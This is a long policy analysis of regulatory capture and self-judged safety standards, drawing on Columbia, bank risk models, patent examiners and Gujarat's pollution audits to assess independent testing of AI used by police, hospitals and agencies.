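The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had hit the shuttle. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but shuttle programme managers decided they didn't need any. Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem.

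The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that the shuttle programme controlled both the engineering and the safety work meant to check it. The programme could decide how much safety advice to "buy" from NASA's centres, so the safety experts' jobs depended on the managers they oversaw. In 2001 NASA's inspector general criticised overlapping safety responsibilities at the Johnson Space Center. By 2003 one official there represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA's headquarters in safety decisions. Before each launch this official organised a safety review for headquarters that included the official's own work.

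Outsiders had warned NASA several times that its safety oversight wasn't independent enough. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office independent of the rest of the agency. NASA created the office, but much of the safety work still relied on other programmes for money. Congress's auditors complained about this in 1990, and another team found in 1999 that the safety organisation still wasn't independent enough. In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" to each launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the others, so that any of the three could stop a launch. Less than a year later, NASA still had no such office.

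The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had to change who made the decisions, because better procedures wouldn't be enough. It recommended making an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements "and all waivers to them". "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said in an article by Warwick.

The board also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force and faces no pressure over cost or schedule. About 2.9 per cent of the Air Force's launches failed, compared with 14.6 per cent of commercial ones. The difference fits the board's argument, but the Air Force may also have used more reliable rockets or spent more on each launch.

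### What did the safer operators have in common?

| | US Navy submarines | US nuclear plants | Nimrod | Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could relax the safety rules or accept a risk | A technical authority separate from programme managers | The NRC for legal rules, INPO for its own standards | A project team under pressure to save money | The shuttle programme |
| Who was in danger | Mainly the crew | Staff and neighbours, with costs for every reactor owner | The crew | The crew |
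| Pressure on money | Fairly low for SUBSAFE | Depends on the company | Severe | Severe |
| Outside check | Limited, though Naval Reactors is partly in the Energy Department | The NRC | A paid adviser, but no independent regulator until 2010 | Advisers who couldn't stop a launch |

Danger to an operator's own people doesn't explain the difference, because submariners, the Nimrod's crew and Columbia's astronauts would all die if their craft failed. As with the Army's Bradley, the people who made the decisions about the Nimrod and Columbia weren't the ones in danger. A project team in an office accepted the Nimrod's risks, and managers on the ground decided that pictures of Columbia weren't needed.

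All four kinds of equipment also fail in ways that nobody can miss. An operator has to investigate a sunken submarine or a melted reactor core, but the warning signs before an accident are easier to ignore. The Nimrod fleet had a history of fuel leaks, and foam had hit the shuttle many times. People became used to these events because they hadn't killed anyone.

An outside regulator may help, and INPO's own supporters thought INPO needed one. But Naval Reactors managed without an outside regulator like the NRC, so strong separation inside an organisation may sometimes do the same job. The Navy's engineers could refuse a waiver and programme managers couldn't overrule them, which is much stronger separation than a safety office with a reporting line.

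The successful Navy programmes also differed from NASA's in funding. The Columbia board described SUBSAFE as relatively immune to budget pressure. NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 per cent in the 1990s, according to Warwick, and the ministry was cutting costs while the Nimrod's safety case was under way. NASA's managers might have made better decisions under the same structure with more money, or an independent authority might have lost its best engineers in the cuts. We can't tell from these cases whether structure or funding explains the different results.

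Four cases chosen because their results were already known can't prove a general rule. NASA's team picked the Navy programmes as examples of high reliability, and nobody searched as hard for operators that separated safety from schedule and still had a disaster. Investigators who know an accident happened will also look for faults in the organisation, and they could probably find some at a safe one. Flying a shuttle into orbit may also be more dangerous than running a submarine reactor, however good the managers are.

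A bad safety system can also go years without an accident. In 1996 NASA's own safety advisory panel reviewed the contract that handed much of the shuttle's safety work to a private company, and concluded that the contract hadn't created unacceptable risks. Anyone choosing four cases in 2002 might reasonably have listed the shuttle as a programme made safer by the lessons of Challenger, and the Nimrod as an aircraft with more than 30 years of successful service.

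## What do studies of capture say about public bodies?

Economists and political scientists have also looked beyond single operators, such as the US Navy and NASA, for patterns in the records of thousands of power plants, bank loans and patent applications. Much of their work grew out of a theory about companies that influence regulation in their own favour. That theory is a poor fit for a police force that judges its own software.

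### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries want things only the state can give them, such as subsidies or rules that keep competitors out, and that they usually get the regulation they want. He tested this partly by looking at the weight limits US states set for lorries in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many lorries, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from lorries.

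Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though readers have come to identify the article with that idea. Fifty years after Stigler's article, a reassessment in ProMarket, published online by a University of Chicago research centre named after him, argued that he had overclaimed when he wrote that industry acquires regulation "as a rule". Tobacco companies, for example, have fought many rules and lost.

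Carpenter and Moss complained that most people who allege capture don't try to prove that an industry caused anything. Their definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes, requires proof of the industry's intent and of a shift away from the public interest. Anyone trying to prove capture therefore has to establish what the public interest was. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one way is to look at the laws Congress has passed and the courts have upheld, and then ask whether officials have followed those laws or the industry's wishes.

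Capture also varies in degree. Moss and Carpenter call capture strong if the regulation does the public more harm than good, and weak if the regulation still does some good but less than it could. They suspect that nearly all regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. A weakly captured rule is worth repairing, but the public might be better off without a strongly captured one.

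### Why a user that judges itself is a different case

The British police chiefs who lowered the face-recognition threshold in 2024 would probably not count as captured under the Carpenter and Moss test. Nothing in the published documents suggests that Cognitec, which made the software, asked for the change. No outside interest had to persuade the chiefs, because their own forces already wanted the investigative leads.

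The interest that prevailed was also partly the public's. When a company weakens a safety rule to save money, it gains and the public loses, but the public does want the police to catch burglars. The police gave a lot of weight to that part of their job and little to their duty to treat people equally. Carpenter's suggestion of looking to the law helps somewhat, since that duty is a legal one. But the law doesn't specify how many leads a force should give up to spare one innocent person a false match.

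The usual remedies for capture wouldn't have changed the threshold. A register of lobbyists, a ban on gifts or a rule that officials must wait before joining a company they have regulated can weaken an outsider's influence, but these measures don't restrain a police force that sets its own standard. Self-judgement may also be harder to detect, because it leaves no donations or private meetings for journalists to discover. If the user writes the first standard for a new system, there may be no stricter version to compare it with.

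A user can have both problems. A hospital might set a lenient standard because it relies on its sepsis software and because the supplier has persuaded its managers that strict tests are unnecessary. Stopping the supplier's influence would then remove only some of the bias.

### Do public bodies follow safety rules better than companies?

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how well publicly and privately owned facilities in the US complied with the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. Because the two groups do similar work under the same rules, the comparison is a fairly direct test of whether a public hospital, which has no shareholders, puts safety ahead of money more often than a private one. The study used official records on more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and on more than 4,200 water utilities from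 2010 to 2013, according to Marginal Revolution's *Governments are more likely than businesses to break pollution regulations* (2015).

The table shows how public facilities differed, on average, from similar private ones, according to the researchers' own summary (Teodoro and Konisky 2015, in *Environmental Regulation*).

| Law and facilities | Violations by public facilities | Punishment of public violators |
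|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act: power plants and hospitals | 9% more likely to be out of compliance, 20% more likely to have a high-priority violation | 1% less likely to receive a punitive sanction, 20% less likely to receive a fine |
| Safe Drinking Water Act: water utilities | 14% more health violations, 29% more likely to have a monitoring violation | 3% less likely to face formal enforcement |

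These differences are relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 private plants broke the air rules, about 109 in every 1,000 similar public plants would. The public facilities were therefore only somewhat worse, and the differences in punishment were very small except in fines.

The largest difference was in monitoring. Water utilities test their own water and report the results, and failing to do this properly is a monitoring violation. A hospital that has to check its own AI system is in a similar position. A missed test also hides other problems, so the public utilities may have had more health violations than the records show.

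Teodoro and Konisky explain the pattern by the different pressures on companies and public bodies. A company weighs the cost of obeying a rule against the risk of a fine, and can often pass the cost on to its customers. The manager of a town's waterworks needs political support to raise water bills or buy new equipment. A fine on the town penalises the same public that the regulator is trying to protect. A regulator can also seldom realistically close a public body. Teodoro and Konisky give the example of the Environmental Protection Agency, which could hardly put the US Navy out of business. Public bodies may also have political allies who side with them against the regulator.

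Some of the difference could have other causes. The researchers could adjust only for differences that appear in the records, and public plants may be older or serve poorer places in ways the records don't show. But a shortage of money also fits the researchers' explanation, since a town whose voters won't pay for a new filter will break the rules however much its engineers care about clean water.

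The private plants in the comparison also depended on their equipment, so the results are better evidence about public ownership than about dependence. They also concern users who broke a regulator's rules rather than users who wrote their own. Even so, they are a good reason not to trust a public body's safety standards merely because it doesn't make a profit, and they suggest that an outside regulator of police or hospital AI would need other powers besides fines. An order to stop using a system, for instance, wouldn't take money from the public, although it could interrupt a service people need.

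### Would splitting an agency help?

When a public body both does a job and regulates its safety, one remedy is to give the two missions to separate agencies. The US government did this after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, when it broke up its Minerals Management Service. The agency had leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the revenue while also regulating the safety of the rigs, and critics blamed this combination for lax safety rules. According to the Cato Institute's *Structured to Fail*, Japan's nuclear safety agency faced the same criticism after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, because it was supposed to promote nuclear power as well as oversee it.

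In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Christopher Carrigan (2018), a scholar of public policy, compared a broad set of US federal agencies and found that those with more programmes performed worse, as most experts on public administration had expected. But counting programmes doesn't directly measure conflict between goals, since an agency can run ten programmes that all serve the same one. Governments may also give the most programmes to agencies that already have the hardest work.

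Even if agencies with several missions do worse on average, splitting them might not help. In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan disputed the common view that competing missions had undermined the regulators involved in the oil spill, the financial crisis and Fukushima. He combined statistics with a detailed history of the US offshore drilling regulator, and argued that keeping the missions together can be better. Two agencies have to coordinate work that one could do alone, and the safety agency may lose access to what the other one knows.

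A split also leaves both agencies under the same politicians, so a government that wants more oil will put pressure on the safety agency too. Similarly, the Pentagon's independent test office couldn't stop the defence secretary from cutting its staff in 2025.

This affects the chief AI officers in US departments, who promote AI and can also waive the tests for it. A department could instead give the waiver power to an official who doesn't gain from rapid adoption, but that official would still have to rely on the chief AI officer's staff to explain what a system does and why a test would get in the way. The change would work best for waivers that an outsider can judge from written evidence.

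### When banks measured their own risk

German banks provide the clearest evidence of what can happen when an organisation's own estimates determine how strictly a standard applies to it. A bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' capital, so that the owners bear the first losses if borrowers don't repay. Until 2007 the rules assigned loans to broad classes of risk. The international agreement Basel II then let banks estimate the risk of default with their own models, once a regulator had approved them. Regulators hoped this would match capital more closely to the real risk.

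The regulators wrote the formula that turns a bank's estimate of a borrower's chance of default into a capital requirement. For a typical loan of €1 million to a company, with the formula's standard assumptions, a bank that estimates a 2 per cent chance of default in a year needs about €92,000 of capital. If it estimates 1 per cent for the same loan, it needs about €74,000, which is about a fifth less.

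German banks adopted the new approach in stages, so Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, could compare loans under the banks' own models with loans under the traditional rules. They found that the models systematically underestimated the default rate by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. On these figures, a bank that predicted defaults on 1 per cent of its loans would have seen defaults on 1.5 to 2 per cent. Loans made under the new approach defaulted more often and lost more money, yet banks had to hold less capital against them.

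The banks also estimated the risk of loans that were still under the traditional rules, and *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a companion study, found that those estimates were not too optimistic. These loans went through the same economy, so a recession alone probably doesn't explain the error in the estimates for loans under the new approach. The main difference was that the estimates for loans under the traditional rules didn't affect how much capital the bank needed. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans under the new approach, which suggested to Behn and colleagues that the banks knew these loans were riskier than the models showed.

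The banks controlled only the measurement of risk, not the rules or the amount of capital a given risk required, but that was enough to weaken the standard. In Crawford and Sobel's model of expert advice, an outsider discounts what a biased expert reports. The Basel formula used each approved estimate without any such discount, so a bank could lend all the capital that a low estimate saved. Behn and colleagues report that large banks used these savings to expand their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had kept the traditional approach. They conclude that simpler rules may work better where complex ones are too hard to supervise.

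In 2017 bank regulators agreed on something between the two. A bank's own models can't bring its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of the figure that the standard rules would give. This floor resembles the cap in the delegation model, because the bank can still use what it knows but can't gain more than a fixed amount from an optimistic estimate.

A hospital that measures the error rate of its own sepsis software is in a similar position to the banks if a regulator uses the result to decide whether the software may stay in use. The banks had more to gain from a small error, because slightly lower estimates on thousands of loans were worth a lot of money. A hospital also suffers when its software misses a sick patient, while a bank's losses from a bad loan may come years after the manager who approved it has left. So the bias could well be smaller in hospitals, but the banks'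 example shows that having an outsider control the threshold isn't enough to prevent it.

### Do close ties make people lenient or careful?

Research on the "revolving door", the movement of staff between regulators and the companies they regulate, looks at individuals who have a stake in a future job. It provides good evidence on whether ties to industry corrupt people's judgement or come with greater expertise. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) examines more than a million applications to the US patent office. Many patent examiners leave after a few years for better-paid jobs, mostly at law firms that file patents for inventors, so examiners often rule on applications from firms that might soon hire them.

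The patent office assigns applications to the examiners in each specialist group roughly at random, so examiners can't pick easy cases from firms they like. Examiners who later joined a firm had granted it 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents than they granted others. They also granted 6.2 to 11 per cent more to other firms in the same postal district as their later employer, where they might have hoped to find a job. The patents they granted to their later employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations, which suggests they had let weaker inventions through.

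A patent examiner might favour a firm out of honest respect for its work, and join it later for the same reason. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this explanation by looking at the job market. The favouritism was strongest in years when companies were hiring and weaker in recessions, which respect alone wouldn't explain. Examiners who later left the patent office also favoured firms near their old university, while those who stayed didn't. This doesn't require a secret deal, because an examiner may just avoid annoying a firm that could offer a job next year.

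The same ambition has a more favourable side among credit analysts. Investment banks package loans into securities, pay agencies such as Moody's to rate how safe those securities are, and hire many of the agencies' analysts. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) followed 245 Moody's analysts and 24,406 of their ratings from 2000 to 2009. A separate team at Moody's corrected ratings that turned out to be wrong, so Kempf could measure each analyst's accuracy using corrections the analyst didn't control.

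Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their colleagues were 78 per cent more likely to get a job at a leading investment bank. Kempf then looked at times when an analyst's chance of such a job rose for outside reasons, such as banks hiring more people. When that chance rose by one standard deviation, the analysts' ratings became 38 to 44 per cent more accurate. The hope of a job in the industry seems to have made them work harder.

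However, analysts who were optimistic about one bank's securities were more likely to end up at that bank. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, similarly found that analysts who rated companies inflated their ratings of a future employer before they moved, but not their ratings of other companies. The inflation was modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

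A tie to an industry can therefore have the opposite effect from a tie to one company. Analysts who want to impress every bank have a reason to rate securities accurately, but wanting a job at a particular bank gives them a reason to please it. So Kempf favors barring analysts only from banks whose securities they have recently rated, rather than from all banks. Tabakovic and Wollmann also hesitate to recommend long waiting periods, because these could deter talented people from becoming examiners. Votes on US drug committees suggest a similar difference between ties to one company and ties to several, but the evidence is weaker.

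Accuracy helped the analysts' careers because other people could eventually see who had been right. Hospital staff who test AI software may have the same incentive if they publish their results and other hospitals can repeat the test. If only their managers see the results, staff may find it safer to please them. A rating agency can also reassign an analyst whose case involves a likely employer, but a police force can't withdraw from every case that involves crime.

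### What studies of AI policy can and can't establish

Studies of capture in AI have focused on the companies that build it. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how industry influences it. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. Experts in 15 interviews mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and away from others. Direct advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and companies' control of information about their own systems in 9.

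Most of the experts didn't think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, although many worried about the industry's influence. They mainly feared that this influence would lead to weak rules or none. This differs from Stigler's original idea, in which established companies often want strict rules to keep out competitors. The experts also gave 14 different goals for AI regulation, which makes it hard to show that a policy has moved away from the public interest.

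These numbers measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed any rule. An expert may notice a public dinner with lobbyists and never hear about a phone call that mattered more. The experts also weren't a random sample, and much has changed since early 2024, when no rules specifically for general-purpose AI were yet in force in the US, Britain or the European Union.

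Some of the experts did mention public users. An AI ethics researcher said that the attention to text and image generators lets police, military and surveillance uses go unnoticed. A former congressional staff member said that companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the armed forces, which know far more about their own statistics than any critic does. A police force has the same advantage when it defends its software with its own count of leads.

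Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to map the ways of influencing regulation from news reports. They sorted these into 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and political donations to hyping a technology or retaliating against whistleblowers, then labelled 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The articles most often reported attempts to shape public debate, or companies ignoring or stretching laws on matters such as privacy and copyright. The most common argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

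The counts depend heavily on which articles the team chose. Twenty-five came from a collection the researchers had shared among themselves because the articles were about this subject, and 75 came from the news agency Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group but only 3 per cent of the second. Two people labelled each article separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final list. Before that discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. This is a reasonable way to build a set of categories, but the initial differences show that careful readers can disagree about whether an article describes capture at all.

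Many of the 249 instances also wouldn't meet the Carpenter and Moss test. A company that breaks a privacy law has harmed the public, but it hasn't necessarily changed the law or the way officials enforce it. A lobbyist may try to weaken a rule and fail. Birhane and colleagues say they didn't try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, though they call on policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that companies try to influence AI regulation in many ways.

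*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at one channel, the written comments that US agencies usually invite from the public when considering a new rule. According to one theory, companies can win by overwhelming officials with technical material that nobody else has the resources to answer. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 government proposals and requests for information about AI, and used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited.

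In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. But a company can describe its own tests without citing anything, and it can make its best arguments in a private meeting. The study also doesn't cover what the agencies did with the comments. Counting the comments that an agency mentions could overstate their influence, because research Tran and colleagues cite on 854 other federal rules found that about two-thirds of such mentions came with no change to the binding text.

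None of the three studies separates public bodies that use AI from other parts of government. Tran and colleagues put all government commenters in one group, so a police department that wants to keep its software would count the same as a city's privacy office. Wei and colleagues studied only the influence of companies. Birhane and colleagues warn that governments depend deeply on large technology companies' infrastructure, and cite research on how partnerships with these companies can foster that dependence. This dependence could give a supplier influence over a user's standards, but the researchers didn't measure whether it has.

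A better test of users could copy the comparison that worked for German banks. Researchers could ask hospitals to estimate the error rates of two similar AI systems. One estimate would be used to decide whether the hospital may keep the system, and the other would be used only for internal planning. If the first estimate kept turning out too low and the second didn't, the hospitals' stake in keeping the system would be the likely cause. Until someone does this, the British police documents remain unusually direct evidence about an AI user, but they cover only one decision about one system.

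## How can users contribute without having the final say?

A hospital can tell a regulator which patients its sepsis software tends to miss without deciding how many missed patients are acceptable. Standards bodies, regulators and AI companies have set up or proposed several ways to divide the work like this. They differ mainly in which decision the user gives up. Most are too new to have much of a track record with AI, and the best evidence for any of them comes from a trial in Indian factories.

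### Seats on a committee

The mildest arrangement lets users vote on a standard but not decide it alone. The American National Standards Institute accredits the organisations that write voluntary US standards. Under its rules (ANSI, 2025), these organisations should seek a balance of interests. By the traditional test of balance, no single interest category can have more than a third of the seats on a committee that approves a safety standard, or more than half for other standards. The organisations must consider at least three categories: producers, users and people with a general interest.

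Users therefore keep a vote on everything in the standard, including the threshold. How well this protects third parties depends on who else votes. ANSI's example of a voting rule requires approval from two-thirds of those who vote. Suppose a committee on face-recognition software has four members from police forces, four from software companies and four others. The police can't pass a lax standard alone, but they and the companies together have the eight votes needed. The two groups may well agree, since a strict threshold would give the police fewer leads and might lose a company its contract. The other four members would then be outvoted, even if they all sided with people who could be mistaken for suspects.

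More categories would help. ANSI allows a separate one for the "directly affected public". With four categories of three members each, the police and the companies would have only six of the twelve votes. But standards bodies don't always create one for the affected public. A 2026 standard for repairing medical devices, listed by ANSI, has categories for industry, regulators, users and general interest, but no separate one for patients.

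The balance rule is also fairly weak. A committee that fails it has to try to recruit more widely, but it can carry on working. Nobody has to check whether one group dominated the process unless an interested party complains in writing. ANSI forbids "undue financial barriers" to taking part. Even so, a police force can send a paid employee to every meeting, while someone who was wrongly arrested would have to take time off work.

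The main drawback is delay. Public comment on a draft can take 60 days, and a substantive change requires another round of comments, which is slow for software that changes several times a year. NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) require its information technology laboratory to follow ANSI's rules, so the US government has a body that could write an AI standard this way.

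Li found that grant reviewers' expertise slightly outweighed their bias, which offers some indirect support for giving users seats. But Li didn't test whether a third is the right limit.

### A minimum that users can only tighten

An outside body can set a minimum standard and let users go further. A police force, for example, could accept fewer false matches than the cap allows, but not more. In the delegation model, the best cap did at least as well as any other way of setting the level that didn't require outside tests.

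The minimum standard should limit errors rather than fix the software's settings. A score of 0.85 may not mean the same thing in two companies' face-recognition software, so a rule that fixed the score could become useless when a police force changed supplier. A rule that limited false matches to a certain number per 1,000 searches would still work.

"Tighter" can also be ambiguous, because most AI systems make two kinds of error. A hospital that raises the threshold for its sepsis alarm gets fewer false alarms but misses more patients with sepsis. An outsider who limited only false alarms would leave the hospital free to do this. The outsider has to limit both errors, or decide which one mainly harms people who have no say.

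India's pollution laws show that a minimum standard can fail without good measurements. National laws set the minimum standards, but the states do nearly all the enforcement, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Industrial pollution stayed high despite the strict rules. In the state of Gujarat, this was partly because the regulator couldn't trust the readings it received.

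### Who picks and pays the assessor?

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules included safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, they couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years running, and the regulator could bar them for false reports.

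Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper one cost around 40,000 for a typical textile factory. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator tested a different system on all 473 factories in two industrial regions that appeared to need this kind of audit. They chose about half at random, 233 according to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. The other factories kept the old system. The new one had four parts:

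- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

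To check the auditors' reports under the old system, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some of the factories still using it. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors put 73 per cent of factories in the narrow band just below the limit, while the colleges found 19 per cent there. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings wrongly showed a factory within the limit.

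Under the new system, false passes of this kind fell by about 80 per cent, to around 5 per cent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at factories that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors joining the trial.

The factories also cut their emissions, by 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, which was published by the four researchers' own research network. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest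 audits seem to have changed behaviour only where a bad result was likely to bring a penalty. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory's findings on police face searches were also honest, but the police did not risk a penalty.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, though the benefit estimate relies on strong assumptions and the cost estimate leaves out part of what factories spent on cleaning up. They couldn't tell which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They argue that some of the changes would do little alone, because a factory could still shop for a lenient auditor even if a central fund paid the auditors. The trial lasted two years, and the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors if it had run longer.

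In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, using software so that neither the auditors nor the regulator could choose who audited whom.

The factories resemble many AI users because they ran the equipment and their neighbours suffered the harm. After the reform, factories could no longer choose their assessor or control the fee, but the pollution limits, which they had never set, stayed the same. AI tests would be harder to check. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same method and should get a similar number, but two laboratories that test sepsis software may disagree because they chose different patients or defined sepsis differently. A bonus for matching a second test would therefore work only if someone had first specified the method.

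### A clearinghouse for AI audits

The Federation of American Scientists, a US nonprofit that develops policy proposals, wants something similar for AI. Its September memo, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), objects that safety claims for AI rely on tests by the developer or by a firm the developer has picked. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, raise money through a fee that companies opt into, and assign an auditor to each job. Random or neutral assignment and pooled money were two of the four parts of Gujarat's reform.

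The memo is about developers, but a clearinghouse could do the same for users. A police force, for example, would still describe its work to the auditor and supply the data, but it would no longer choose an auditor it found agreeable or threaten to hire another one next year.

The voluntary fee may be a weakness. Factories in Gujarat faced closure by law if they didn't submit an audit, yet about 30 per cent of those in the trial submitted none in a typical year. Duflo and colleagues found signs that these included especially dirty factories. An AI company or police force with something to hide could avoid an audit even more easily if the law let it decline.

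Expertise is also scarce. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, but if only three or four laboratories can test a certain kind of AI, each will soon have worked with every large customer, and assigning them at random won't prevent close ties. The clearinghouse would also depend on the government that oversees it. The federation itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and the Pentagon's test office lost half its staff on one official's order.

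Other proposals would leave more to private bodies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would take advice from industry and civil society and publish clear rules on who counts as an independent assessor. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a group that campaigns for outside checks on AI, favours a "competitive marketplace" of licensed organisations that verify whether systems meet the government's standards. Competition could bring in more experts and lower prices. But certified auditors also competed under Gujarat's old system, partly by skipping work. A licensing scheme would need random assignment or frequent repeat tests to avoid the same result.

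### Europe's rules for police and border agencies

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats some public users as a special case. Article 43 sets out how a developer must check a high-risk system before it goes into use. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the check may involve a "notified body", an assessor approved by a national government. The developer can normally choose which one, but if the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a market surveillance authority carries out the assessment instead.

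Under Article 74, that authority must be the country's data-protection regulator or another body with the same legal guarantees of independence. Police forces therefore can't use an assessor from their own ministry unless the assessor has those guarantees. They still decide whether to buy the system and how to use it within the Act's rules.

The protection has a large gap. If the developer of a biometric system fully follows the EU's official technical standards, it can do the check itself, even if its customer is the police. For most other high-risk police systems, such as software that helps estimate whether someone will reoffend, the Act requires only the developer's own check. A separate authority can still investigate a system once it is in use, but by then the police may depend on it. If that authority had also approved the system, it would have to look for its own mistakes.

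The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the duties for high-risk systems in fields such as law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Articles 43 and 74 are in other parts of the Act, so they appear to keep the general start date of 2 August 2026. But the requirements an assessor would apply in the check before use aren't in force until December 2027, so the earlier date makes little practical difference to that check, and nobody can yet say how well the arrangement works.

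An authority needs staff whom data-protection regulators may not have. Their lawyers know when a police force may keep a photograph, but testing face-recognition software takes engineers and a large set of pictures. The authority also needs a right to see test results promptly, which Britain's regulator lacked in the case of the police's face search.

The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence agency could use the same face-recognition software as the police without any assessment under the Act, even though a false match by the agency might do more harm. Governments have some reason to keep foreign or EU officials away from their secrets, but the exemption also removes the outside check on the users who are hardest for journalists and courts to examine.

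### When the test has to stay secret

A government can give outsiders security clearance instead of excluding them. The NSA's hacking test under Executive Order 14409 is an obvious place to try this. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) argues that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch errors.

The federation wants federally funded research centres to run the test. These are nonprofit institutions such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, which already do secret work for the government. Their contracts restrict work for others, so AI companies can't become their paymasters. The proposed procedure, set out in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), works like this:

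1. The agencies named in the order write the secret test, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Pentagon assigns it to a research centre.
3. The centre runs the test on isolated computers and keeps full records.
4. It sends its sponsor a classified report that the model exceeds each threshold, doesn't exceed it, or can't be placed either way.
5. The NSA's director makes the final decision with that report in hand.

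The NSA would lose only the job of running the test. It would still help write the questions and would decide what the answers mean. Critics of the order want a bigger change, but under this one the director would have to overrule a written record to label a model in a way that suits the agency. The federation points to a similar split in how the government approves cloud computing services, where accredited assessors test the service and officials accept or reject the risk.

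The federation suggests a budget of $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, for 15 to 30 tests a year. After the first year, each test would cost about $0.7 million to $3.3 million. The work would take the equivalent of 38 to 58 full-time specialists, which is under 1 per cent of the research-centre staff time that Congress lets the Pentagon buy. But few of those staff know how to test AI models, and the NSA and the developers also want to hire the ones who do. The federation says its figures are rough because the Pentagon doesn't publish how it divides this staff time.

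An extra assessor would also add time to a review that is meant to take at most 30 days. The federation considers this worthwhile because a more credible test gives developers a better reason to volunteer. It doubts that the civilian centre at NIST could test enough models quickly enough on its small budget.

The harder objection is that these centres are independent of AI companies but not of the Pentagon, which funds them and includes the NSA. They must disclose their activities fully to their sponsoring agency, and a centre that often contradicted the NSA might get a smaller contract next time. The federation accepts that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" and argues only that they would be better than the present arrangement. That seems right, though the Nimrod's paid adviser shows the risk of using assessors who need their customer's goodwill.

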